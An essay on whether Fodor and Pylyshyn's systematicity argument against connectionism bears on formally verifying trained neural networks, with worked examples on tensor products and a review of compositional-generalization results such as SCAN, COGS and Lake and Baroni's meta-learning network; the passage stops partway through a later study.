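# Do the classic systematicity objections to connectionism bear on verifying modern neural networks?

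## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn object to, and what does it mean to verify a network?

Connectionism models the mind with networks of many simple units joined by weighted connections. It became popular in the 1980s, and today's neural networks, including language models, descend from it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks cannot explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought systematicity. A person, animal or machine has it to the extent that the ability to represent or process one item comes with the ability to represent or process its structural variants.

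Neural network verification is a younger subject, a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove claims about how a trained network will behave on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such proofs matter most where failures are dangerous, as in robots and autonomous vehicles. The field has held an annual competition between verification programs since 2020, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

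Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection seems relevant to verification because, if nothing in a network's design connects how it handles different sentences, a proof about the network might have to cover each sentence separately. Whether it would depends on exactly what they claimed and what a verifier proves.

### Networks and symbol systems

Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with connectionists about how representations relate to one another. Both camps held that mental states represent things in the world. They were not arguing about explicit rules or parallel processing, since a symbol-processing machine can have its rules wired in and can run many operations at once.

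The units in a connectionist architecture are related only as causes and effects. Each unit receives numbers as input, typically does little more than add them up, and changes its state according to the sum. Every connection has a weight that scales what passes along it. The weights are the network's only form of memory, and the network learns by changing them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a modern network in nearly the same terms. Its layers of units compute weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions or billions of examples, to improve performance.

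A classical architecture, the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured, is modelled on the digital computer and has two defining features. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, its operations apply to representations because of their form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn use the inference from "A and B" to "A" as an example. In the network, one node is labelled "A&B" and another "A", and a connection makes activity in the first cause activity in the second. The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Both machines draw the inference, but on the tape "A" is literally a part of "A&B", and the same operation will extract the left-hand side of any other conjunction, however long. The network's nodes have no such parts. Their labels are only for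 the human reader, so swapping them doesn't affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does.

Some connectionists hoped to do without constituent structure by giving the network units for people in roles, so that the thought that John loves Mary would consist of the active units John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the same units would then be active in someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as in someone who believes that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Units for finer roles, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would separate these two beliefs, but the network would need about as many primitive units as the language has sentences. John-as-subject would also still be no more related to John-as-object than to any other unit in the network.

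### The argument from systematicity

The argument starts from language. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others. A native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can always also say that the girl loves John.

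Grammar explains why. A sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, in that order. Someone who knows this rule, and knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, can understand every sentence the rule makes from these words, including "John loves John". If sentences had no parts, understanding one would help with another no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".

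Fodor and Pylyshyn then made the same argument about thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the explanation should again be that the two mental representations consist of the same parts, arranged differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same pattern in animals. An animal that lacked it could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but no amount of training would teach it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They admitted that this is an empirical matter, but were prepared to bet that such animals are rare, apart from special cases like a response to the shape of a predator. They called a mind made up of isolated abilities "punctate", and nobody has a mind like that, able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

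A designer can build a connectionist network with nodes for both aRb and bRa, or one with a node for aRb alone. A classical machine that infers P from "P and Q" by detaching a part will infer P from "P and Q and R" in the same way, but a network might make only one of these inferences. It might simplify conjunctions with one, three or five members and fail on those with two, four or six, or it might simplify only premises acquired on Tuesdays. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that connectionist architecture is "utterly indifferent" among these possibilities and "tolerates gaps in cognitive capacities". Since real minds do not have such gaps, they concluded that the mind, considered as a system of representations, is not a connectionist network.

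Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw an obvious reply: connectionists could simply stipulate that every network in nature with an aRb node also has a bRa node. This would describe the regularity correctly without explaining it. They demanded a mechanism that enforces the regularity, and the only one they knew of was classical architecture.

A classical system can fail to be systematic. For instance, its grammar could allow "a" only in first position and the other names only after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, therefore claim only that classical systems are systematic "by default", meaning that a gap requires an extra clause in the grammar and a reason for including it.

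Productivity, which is easily confused with systematicity, is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that people have this ability and that it also counted against networks, because one can add memory to a computer without changing its program, while adding units to a network changes the machine itself. But productivity is an idealisation, since people utter only finitely many sentences, and leading connectionists rejected it. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follow the rules of grammar but which most listeners can't understand. Systematicity doesn't depend on this idealisation, because two sentences are enough to show it or its absence.

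Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Systematicity depends on it. Understanding "John loves the girl" helps with understanding "the girl loves John" only because "loves" means the same in both. By contrast, knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with the idiom "kicked the bucket", meaning "died". But a system can be compositional without being systematic. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) retell an example from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa of a machine whose sentences are fully compositional, but whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John".

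### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of network units and then give it a language with as much structure as one likes. Their objection was therefore not that networks are too weak to compute what minds compute. Their paper is famous for the dilemma that follows, which McLaughlin (2009) sets out in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it is not an adequate theory of cognitive architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical system, it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

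Implementing a symbol system counts as a defeat for connectionists here only because they had offered a new theory of the mind. A network that runs a symbol system relates to it as circuitry relates to a program, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all" to networks in that role. They also left open a more modest future in which networks handle some mental processes, probably those that amount to statistical inference. *Connectionism and the language of thought* recounts that some connectionists denied that the alleged regularities are genuine, while others, including Paul Smolensky, tried to explain them with non-classical models.

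### What a verifier proves

Verification begins with a specification, which states precisely how a system must behave and for which inputs. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, gives the usual form, which pairs a condition on inputs (the precondition) with a condition on outputs (the postcondition). The network meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition.

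Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits correctly classifies one image of a 7. The network is locally robust at that image if small changes to it do not change the answer. The precondition is that every pixel lies within a small distance ε of its original value, and the postcondition is that 7 still has the highest score. Networks often lack this property. Kwiatkowska shows a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel was changed. A proof of local robustness for the 7 covers only images within ε of it, and does not establish robustness around other images of a 7.

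Testing means running the network on some of the inputs and looking at the results. An example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows how this differs from verification. The "network" is the function f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged, and the specification requires an output of at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. A tester who tries 1, 1.05 and 1.1 sees three passes. But the specification is false, because x = 0.99 is within the permitted range and gives an output of 0.99. One such counterexample is enough to disprove the specification. Passing tests could prove it only if they covered every permitted input, and there are infinitely many between 0.9 and 1.1.

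A verification program, or verifier, returns one of three verdicts, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists as "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true, and complete if it can settle every case. (Some definitions are stricter: *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, and a complete one to finish in finite time.)

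The same function shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose the requirement is now "the output is at least 0.9", which is true, and the verifier saves computation by calculating a generous range for the output, say from 0.8 to 1.2. The range contains every value the function can take, so any requirement that holds throughout the range also holds for the function, and the verifier never certifies a false requirement. But part of the range lies below 0.9, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the requirement is true. *FAME* (2026) describes this "don't know" state in verifiers that use approximate bounds.

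Verification researchers care more about soundness than completeness. In the 2026 competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. An answer of "unknown" scored zero, as did running out of time, which can also happen to a complete method.

Even a sound verdict applies to a deployed system only to the extent that the system computes what the proof assumes. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that a point very close to the boundary of a property may or may not count as a counterexample, depending on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the gap between the theoretical network and its deployments, and includes a case in which the network flips its classifications in one hostile computing environment.

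### Twenty names and ten verbs

A small artificial language can illustrate both the objection and verification. It has 20 names and 10 verbs, and every sentence has the form name, verb, name, so there are 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 sentences. In 200 of them the same name occurs twice, as in "John loves John". The other 3,800 form 1,900 pairs, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", that differ only in who acts on whom. A hypothetical network takes a sentence as input and must output who acts, what the action is and who is acted on.

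Someone who knows the grammar of this language needs 30 words and one rule, while the phrase-book learner needs 4,000 entries. If each sentence can be right or wrong independently of the rest, there are 2 to the power of 4,000 possible patterns of success and failure, and only one of them has no errors. In these terms, Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionist architecture by itself gives no reason to expect the error-free pattern, or any other orderly one, over the rest.

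One possible specification for this network requires the right answer on all 4,000 sentences. Another, closer to systematicity, requires the network to get both sentences right or both wrong in each of the 1,900 pairs. A fully correct network meets both specifications, but a network that gets every sentence wrong also meets the second, so a network can be systematic on these sentences without being correct. Checking the second specification also requires comparing two runs of the same network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language could not express such properties, and a new version came out in 2026 to remove this and other limits.

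For a language this small, a computer can run the network on all 4,000 sentences. If it handles them all correctly, that proves the network is correct for the whole language, however it works inside. But joining two sentences with "and" gives 16 million possible inputs, and joining three gives 64 billion. A guarantee then requires reasoning about many sentences at once, so it matters whether the network treats them alike.

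The 1988 argument is still about explanation, not guarantees. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a population of minds whose language has just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Each mind could store the four as a plain list, which may even be the most efficient way to store so small a language. But the list doesn't explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and never three, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. A verifier only has to establish that one particular list contains the four entries. Anyone who thinks the objection bears on verification therefore has to show how an architecture's failure to explain something about minds in general affects what someone can prove about one trained network.

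## Does an objection about architecture say anything about one trained network?

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about a kind of machine, whereas a verifier works on one machine of that kind. To get from their argument to a verifier's proof, one has to keep three claims apart:

- Claim A: in a given architecture, every setting of the weights produces systematic behaviour.
- Claim B: this trained network behaves systematically.
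- Claim C: someone can prove claim B at an acceptable cost.

The 1988 argument is against claim A, which a single network with a node for aRb and none for bRa is enough to refute. It follows only that some settings of the weights leave such gaps. A newly trained network may have none, and an engineer may be able to prove this from its weights.

Logic alone supports only two inferences. If every setting is systematic, then this one is, and if someone can prove that the network is systematic, then it is. A network can be systematic even if the proof would take too long to carry out, and even if claim A is true, it gives no guarantee until someone proves it.

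A proof of claim A would be valuable because it would have to be produced only once. Engineers could retrain the network or adapt it for a new customer, and the guarantee would still hold without anyone inspecting the new weights. Without such a proof, someone must examine each network separately, and again whenever its weights change.

The guarantee would also reduce the number of tests needed to establish correctness. In the language of 20 names and 10 verbs, suppose an engineer knows that the network gets both sentences right or both wrong in each of the 1,900 pairs. The engineer then needs only 2,100 runs to check all 4,000 sentences, one for each pair and one for each of the 200 sentences that repeat a name.

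The engineer would still need those runs, because a network can be systematically wrong. For example, a network might always swap the two names, so that its output for "John loves Mary" would mean that Mary loves John. It would be wrong on all 3,800 sentences with two different names, and right on the 200 like "John loves John", where the swap changes nothing.

### A list and an interpreter

The four-sentence language that Goodale and Mascarenhas describe gives a simple case in which claim A is false and verification is easy. Suppose the architecture is a list with a slot for each of aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and each slot can be filled or empty. The architecture allows 16 such lists, and 8 of them contain only one of aRb and bRa. But the list with all four slots filled is systematic, and a verifier can prove it by reading four entries.

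Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, describes an imaginary insect-like creature with a mind much like this list. It can think only that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near, and it has one node for each thought. The architecture does not explain why every such creature has all four nodes, but evolution might. Training could likewise explain why an artificial network has systematic settings when its architecture also allows many unsystematic ones.

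Lormand doubts that evolution could work so directly in humans, who have vast numbers of thoughts that vary from person to person. Large numbers are a problem for the verifier too. Reading every entry is practical for 4 or 4,000 sentences, but much less so for the 64 billion inputs formed by joining three of those 4,000 sentences.

Using symbols does not make verification easy. A general symbolic interpreter runs other programs and operates on expressions according to their form. It can perform any operation on "Mary loves John" that it can perform on "John loves Mary". But it could run a program that takes a sentence and a whole number n and correctly reports who acts on whom, unless n has some complicated arithmetical property, in which case the program swaps the names.

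For every n, this program treats the two sentences alike. But it is correct on all inputs only if no whole number has the property. Proving that can be as hard as proving anything in number theory, and no single algorithm can settle every question of this form. If the program exchanges the names only in sentences that begin with "Mary", then even its systematicity depends on the same unproved claim. Architecture may still affect how hard a proof is, but nobody can infer that difficulty from the answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question.

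### Smolensky's tensor products

Some connectionists tried to build networks whose representations would be systematic by construction. The best-known attempt began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes how patterns of activity can represent structured objects such as sentences. Smolensky did not want simply to run a symbol system on network hardware, because he expected the result to be "just as brittle" as existing symbolic AI.

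The method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent (the one who loves) and Mary the role of patient (the one who is loved). Each filler and each role has its own vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of a group of units. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives their tensor product (written ⊗). The network then adds the tensor products for all the bindings to represent the whole structure.

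Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show this, leaving out the verb, which both sentences share. Let John be (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), agent (1, 2) and patient (2, −1). Then:

- John ⊗ agent = (1×1, 1×2, 1×1, 1×2) = (1, 2, 1, 2)
- Mary ⊗ patient = (1×2, 1×−1, −1×2, −1×−1) = (2, −1, −2, 1)
- "John loves Mary" is their sum, (3, 1, −1, 3)

For the other sentence, the same vectors change places:

- Mary ⊗ agent = (1, 2, −1, −2)
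- John ⊗ patient = (2, −1, 2, −1)
- "Mary loves John" is their sum, (3, 1, 1, −3)

The network can also recover the agent of "John loves Mary" from the four numbers. It splits them into the pairs (3, 1) and (−1, 3), then multiplies each pair by the agent vector (1, 2), entry by entry, and adds the results. The first pair gives 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 and the second gives −1×1 + 3×2 = 5. Dividing both by 5, the result of applying the same operation to the agent vector and itself, gives (1, 1), the vector for John. The same steps applied to "Mary loves John" give (1, −1), the vector for Mary. The patient doesn't affect the result because the operation gives zero for the agent and patient vectors (1×2 + 2×−1 = 0).

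A system with these four vectors and this method of combining them can represent both sentences, as well as "John loves John". Smolensky guarantees that different structures stay distinct by requiring the vectors to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, and n such vectors need at least n units. For 30 words and three roles (agent, action and patient), 30 × 3 = 90 units are enough, while a network with one unit per sentence needs 4,000.

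Smolensky uses strings of letters to point out a limit of adding patterns together. If the network holds "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" at once by adding their patterns, it gets (6, 2, 0, 0), but "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" add up to the same numbers. The two pairs contain the same four bindings, so no choice of vectors can separate them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had found the same confusion in networks with units for people in roles. The remedy is to bind each whole sentence to a further role, such as "first clause", which takes more units.

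In simulations, Phillips and Halford found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than human subjects did, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation.

### Are the parts really there?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products do not meet the challenge. In a classical system, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is, and the machine's operations act on that symbol. A tensor product network does not satisfy this stipulation about what counts as a constituent, which Aydede discusses in *Language of Thought*. The pattern for John as agent is (1, 2, 1, 2), but when the network represents the whole sentence, its four units have activities of 3, 1, −1 and 3. No unit has the activity it would have for John as agent alone. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the pattern for John exists only in the theorist's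 calculation, and that an absent pattern cannot cause anything.

They also objected that the systematicity of such a network is optional, because a connectionist can choose to use tensor products but nothing in connectionist architecture requires it. Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, describes their argument as resting on a principle of nomological necessity (necessity by a law of nature). Hadley thought that if their analysis was correct, probably no existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

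Philosophers disagree about whether tensor products answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends them as a way to explain systematic representation without a classical architecture. Lormand thinks they do contain syntactically structured representations, which makes them a new kind of language of thought and so not a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, objects that Fodor and his colleagues accept as explanatory only the kind of account that classical models can give.

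A verifier does not need to settle whether John is "really" a part of the pattern (3, 1, −1, 3), because it can recover John exactly either way. A few lines of algebra prove that the same recovery works for every sentence in the language.

A verifier should worry about the rest of the network. Suppose a later unit takes only the fourth number as input and becomes active when it is positive. It will respond to "John loves Mary", where the number is 3, but not to "Mary loves John", where it is −3. If the network's answers depend on that unit, its behaviour can be unsystematic even though its representations are orderly. Tensor products guarantee something like claim A for the encoding, but not for whatever training adds afterwards.

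### Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either

A classical machine can have the same fault. Kenneth Aizawa's program, for example, never writes "Mary loves John". Aizawa used it to argue that classical theories fail the standard that Fodor and Pylyshyn set for connectionists. He explained that standard with a comparison from astronomy, which Eponon and colleagues retell.

Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, accounted for this by assuming that the large circles carrying the two planets turn in step with the Sun. This gives the right result, but his theory would also have allowed the circles to turn differently. In Copernicus's system, Mercury and Venus orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they could not appear opposite it. A connectionist who adds a special condition to make networks systematic is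 doing what Ptolemy did. Aizawa argued that a classicist does the same by adding that the mind's grammar has no gaps.

A recursive grammar, whose rules apply to their own results, guarantees some connections between the sentences a system can represent. If the system can represent a sentence S, it can also represent "not S" and "not not S". But this does not guarantee that a system that can represent John's loving Mary can also represent Mary's loving John. For any finite set of sentences, one can write a recursive grammar that generates some of them and leaves out the others.

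Hadley agreed that the two theories are in the same position, but concluded that both explain systematicity, because both make it necessary given the right additional assumptions. In *The Systematicity of Inference* (2003), Aizawa answers that a theory does not explain a fact if it needs arbitrary assumptions to make that fact necessary.

For verification, though, it is enough that an assumption makes the fact necessary. An astronomer who knew that Ptolemy's circles really do turn in step with the Sun could prove that Venus will not be opposite the Sun tonight, however arbitrary the assumption. An engineer can likewise impose a condition on a network that no theory of networks requires. Aizawa counts such arbitrary assumptions against a theory of mind, but imposing them is ordinary good practice in engineering. Some architectures, for example, build a symmetry into their wiring for this purpose.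 The guarantee holds as long as someone can show that the network meets the condition and that systematic behaviour follows from it.

Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, share Aizawa's complaint and propose a solution from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Their explanation uses adjunctions, which relate pairs of structure-preserving maps. The sequel, *Categorial Compositionality II* (2011), points out that in a classical system, the rules for writing expressions and the processes that read them must use the same position for the relation symbol, such as before the names. Classical theory does not explain why they should match, and a system that mixed conventions would not be systematic.

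The sequel's remedy is a universal construction, such as the product of two sets. Suppose John and Mary are the possible agents and also the possible patients. A product is then a set with two maps, one giving each member's agent and the other its patient, such that each choice of agent and patient corresponds to exactly one member. The set of all four combinations is a product. If Mary-loves-John is missing, the remaining three still have agents and patients, but they do not form a product, because none has Mary as agent and John as patient. The definition excludes this gap, so the theory needs no extra assumption against it.

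Goodale and Mascarenhas regard this as an improvement to the symbolic view that identifies which symbolic theories must be systematic. But in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* (2016), Phillips and Wilson report that cognitive scientists still had no consensus on what explains systematicity. Their work gives an engineer a precise condition to aim for, but the engineer would still have to prove that a given network's internal states satisfy it.

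Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a recent network and found gaps in its behaviour, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that classical systems are systematic "by default". For sentences like "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", a simple rule that lets any of three names fill any of the three places allows 27 sentences. It takes a longer rule to allow only the four in which Ann does the introducing and the other two names fill the remaining places.

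The default may not hold, since someone may have written the longer rule, but anyone checking a short grammar can see the extra clause. A gap in a trained network, however, may not correspond to any one weight or group of weights that an engineer could find by reading through the weights.

### Behaviour and representation

Much of the confusion about whether networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge comes from using "systematicity" for two properties. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour, which is how a model handles related inputs, from systematic representations, which are internal states built from recombinable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds need such representations, but most machine-learning benchmarks that cite them test only behaviour.

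Vegner and colleagues draw a warning from animal research. In one kind of experiment, an animal sees two items that are either the same or different, and has to choose another pair with the same relation. Researchers used to count success as evidence that the animal understood the relation "same". Later work found that some animals were responding to entropy, a measure of how varied a display is.

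This shortcut never fails with two items, because identical items have zero entropy and different items have the maximum possible for two. If a specification covered only two-item displays, a verifier would correctly certify an entropy detector. But the shortcut can fail on larger displays. If fifteen of sixteen items are identical, the entropy is about a third of a bit out of a possible four, so a detector that treats low entropy as "same" gives the wrong answer. A proof of correct behaviour therefore rules out harmful shortcuts on the inputs it covers, even if no one knows what the system represents.

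Conversely, a model may have systematic representations and still behave unsystematically because a later component interferes, as the unit that reads only the fourth number would. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but is too distracted to show it. To distinguish such a model from one that lacks systematic representations, they recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states represent and how the network uses them.

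Vegner and colleagues grade behaviour on a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations of familiar words if each word appeared in the same grammatical position during training. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner handles words in positions they never occupied in training, so it could understand "Mary loves John" after seeing Mary only as the one who is loved.

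These grades depend on the training data, which a specification normally leaves out. One network might learn the toy language from all 4,000 sentences and another from only 40. If both get every sentence right, both meet the specification, although only the second has shown much ability to generalise. The proof concerns only the trained weights, but how a network learned its behaviour still matters to psychologists and to anyone guessing how it will handle inputs outside the specification.

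### Which kind of systematicity a verifier needs

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, distinguishes four meanings of "the systematicity of thought". The first is the pattern that Fodor and Pylyshyn noticed in people's abilities. The second is the structure of a single thought, which is made of recombinable parts. The third is the order in a whole body of thought, which increases as that body becomes more consistent, coherent and comprehensive, and as it rests more on a few general principles. The fourth is this same order as an ideal that thinkers should strive for but never fully reach.

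Queloz thinks that recent advances have greatly weakened the old challenge, and that Fodor's inference from people's abilities to an inner language was open to doubt anyway. Queloz draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who agreed that thoughts have structure but did not conclude that thinkers manipulate symbols. For Evans, someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability both times, which comes with having the concept of happiness. The structure of thought might then come from how people acquire and use such abilities.

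Queloz's "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that strive for an integrated body of thought. Large language models have not yet met it. They may contradict in one conversation what they asserted in another, and their basic training rewards predicting the next piece of text, which encourages consistency at most indirectly.

A verifier needs some of these kinds of systematicity more than others. The pattern in abilities is closest to something a verifier can prove, since the specification for pairs of sentences already expresses it. The inner structure of thoughts matters earlier, when someone writes the specification. A single line covers all 4,000 sentences of the toy language: for any names x and y and any verb v, the input "x v y" must produce x as agent, v as action and y as patient. This line is short because the sentences have parts, and it would be just as short if the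 network stored the sentences as a list.

Order in a whole body of thought is harder to specify. A specification can define consistency precisely in simple cases, for example by requiring that a model never answer "yes" to both a question and its negation. But coherence and parsimony come in degrees, and Queloz notes that the dimensions of order can conflict, as when a theory can cover more cases only by adding principles. How much of this order people need also depends on the system's job, such as detecting breast cancer or teaching trigonometry.

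The ideal of striving for order differs most from what a verifier proves. For Queloz, a model strives for systematicity if it reliably tends to produce orderly outputs and to correct its lapses. A model that contradicts itself once and then corrects itself can satisfy this ideal, but the contradiction is still a counterexample to any specification that forbids contradictions.

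## How systematically do today's networks behave?

Whether a particular trained network behaves systematically (Claim B) is an empirical question. The usual experiment measures compositional generalization. Researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar parts, then count how many held-back combinations of the same parts it gets right.

### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, a test from 2018, pairs short commands with the actions that carry them out, so "walk twice" goes with WALK WALK. In its best-known version, the training data contain the verb "jump" once, on its own, along with many commands that combine other verbs with words like "twice" and "around". The network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In *Generalization without systematicity*, Baroni and Lake ran this test on recurrent networks, the standard choice for language at the time. They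 report that the networks coped when the new commands differed only slightly from the old ones, but "fail spectacularly" when the task requires systematic skills.

COGS, which followed in 2020, uses English sentences. Given "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the network has to produce a logical formula in which Emma is the one who drew and a balloon is what she drew. COGS tests 21 kinds of generalization, most of which involve a noun or verb that appears only once in the training data.

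A newer architecture did not solve the problem by itself. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave the "jump" test to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. After ordinary training, it made no errors on new commands of the kind it had trained on, but got 99% of the "jump" commands wrong.

### Learning to learn a language

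Lake and Baroni's remedy was a different kind of training, which they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode uses a new miniature language, which a program generates at random, with four words for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange them. The network receives a single string containing 14 example phrases, their translations into rows of coloured circles, and a query phrase to translate. It outputs a row of circles, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct row more likely. Because "dax" may mean red in one episode and "repeat three times" in the next, the network can't rely on word meanings memorised from earlier episodes and has to learn how to work out a language from examples.

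After training on 100,000 such languages, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a language they had kept out of training. It has three function words:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times. If "dax" means red, "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. If "wif" means green, "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
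- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. If "lug" means blue, "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

The rules also combine. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the word "kiki" swaps the whole phrase "wif blicket dax" with "lug", which gives blue green red green.

Twenty-five people took the same test, and 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. The best network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability. It also made some typical human mistakes, which Lake and Baroni had included in its training. A simpler version of the method cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands to 0.22%, and on the COGS tests of new words from 6% to under 1%. But that version still got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training, or when COGS used more complex sentence structures.

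Based on these results, Lake and Baroni wrote that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". But they also say that the network's systematic generalization comes from its training data and is not inherent in the architecture. The same kind of network, trained in the ordinary way, fails the "jump" test. So even taken at face value, their result is evidence for claim B about one network and does not support claim A.

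### Testing the network again

Goodale and Mascarenhas doubted that the network behaved systematically even on its own test language. They took a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, kept the example phrases, and used the original code to generate 100 new query phrases at random. They tested each phrase under every possible pairing of words with colours. The network interpreted 51 of the phrases correctly under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

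They looked closely at one phrase. With English words in place of the invented ones, it reads "red surround green after green thrice", where "surround" stands for "blicket", "after" for "kiki" and "thrice" for "fep". The part after "after" comes first, so the answer is green green green, then red green red. Green is the held-out colour, so the examples show its word only on its own. The network had no trouble with "green surround green after green thrice", which was one of Lake and Baroni's own queries. With "red" in first place, it gave the right answer for only 46% of the pairings. In another 24%, its answer fitted a different way of grouping the words, which a charitable marker might accept. In the remaining 30%, its answer fitted no grouping.

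The network's accuracy varied widely with the held-out colour, which should make no difference. On this phrase it was right 62% of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy to 64%, but accuracy was still only 41% for yellow, compared with 76% for red. The order of the examples has no bearing on what the words mean, so the improvement is itself a sign of unsystematic behaviour.

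Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "thrice" to "repeat n times". Training had included rules that produce between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. Outside the range of two to eight, it could not even copy an answer given in its examples. A new network trained without any rules of length four could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training had included lengths three and five.

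Lake and Baroni appear not to have published a reply, but they had already addressed part of the criticism in their original paper. They wrote that their method works only when a new language resembles the ones in training. This limitation covers the failures at one and nine, but not "red surround green after green thrice", because the network had practised with the same words and rules and with phrases of that length. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do better on such phrases, but nobody has tested people on them.

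Lake has since taken a more moderate position. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, still see a gap between networks and people in compositional behaviour, though one "smaller than ever before". They add that people also follow rules imperfectly, so a fair comparison should hold both to the same standard. That is reasonable when developing a theory of the human mind, but it helps much less with guaranteeing a network's behaviour, because a specification that requires correct answers rules out mistakes even when people would make them too.

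### Parts right, whole wrong

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test languages were. Of the 200 held-out languages Lake and Baroni had used to check their training, 179 had a combination of three function rules that had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. A network could do well on these by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word goes with which rule or colour.

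The network did poorly even on some of these 200 languages, and in the worst it got 41% of the queries right. One function word in that language means "twice" and another "thrice", and the network kept treating "twice" as "thrice". In the only example phrase with "twice", a colour followed by "thrice twice" becomes six circles. Several other examples show that "thrice" makes three circles, so "twice" must double them. Woydt and colleagues think a learner with compositional skills would have worked this out.

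For verification, the kind of mistakes a system makes matters more than the number. A system that always groups words differently from what its designers intended makes regular errors, so someone can find the false assumption and correct it. Errors that appear on one query but not on a near-identical one are worse, because nobody knows what to correct.

Several of the same researchers went further in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, November 2026). They trained their own copy of the network, which got 95.2% of the standard test queries right, and then varied the queries one feature at a time.

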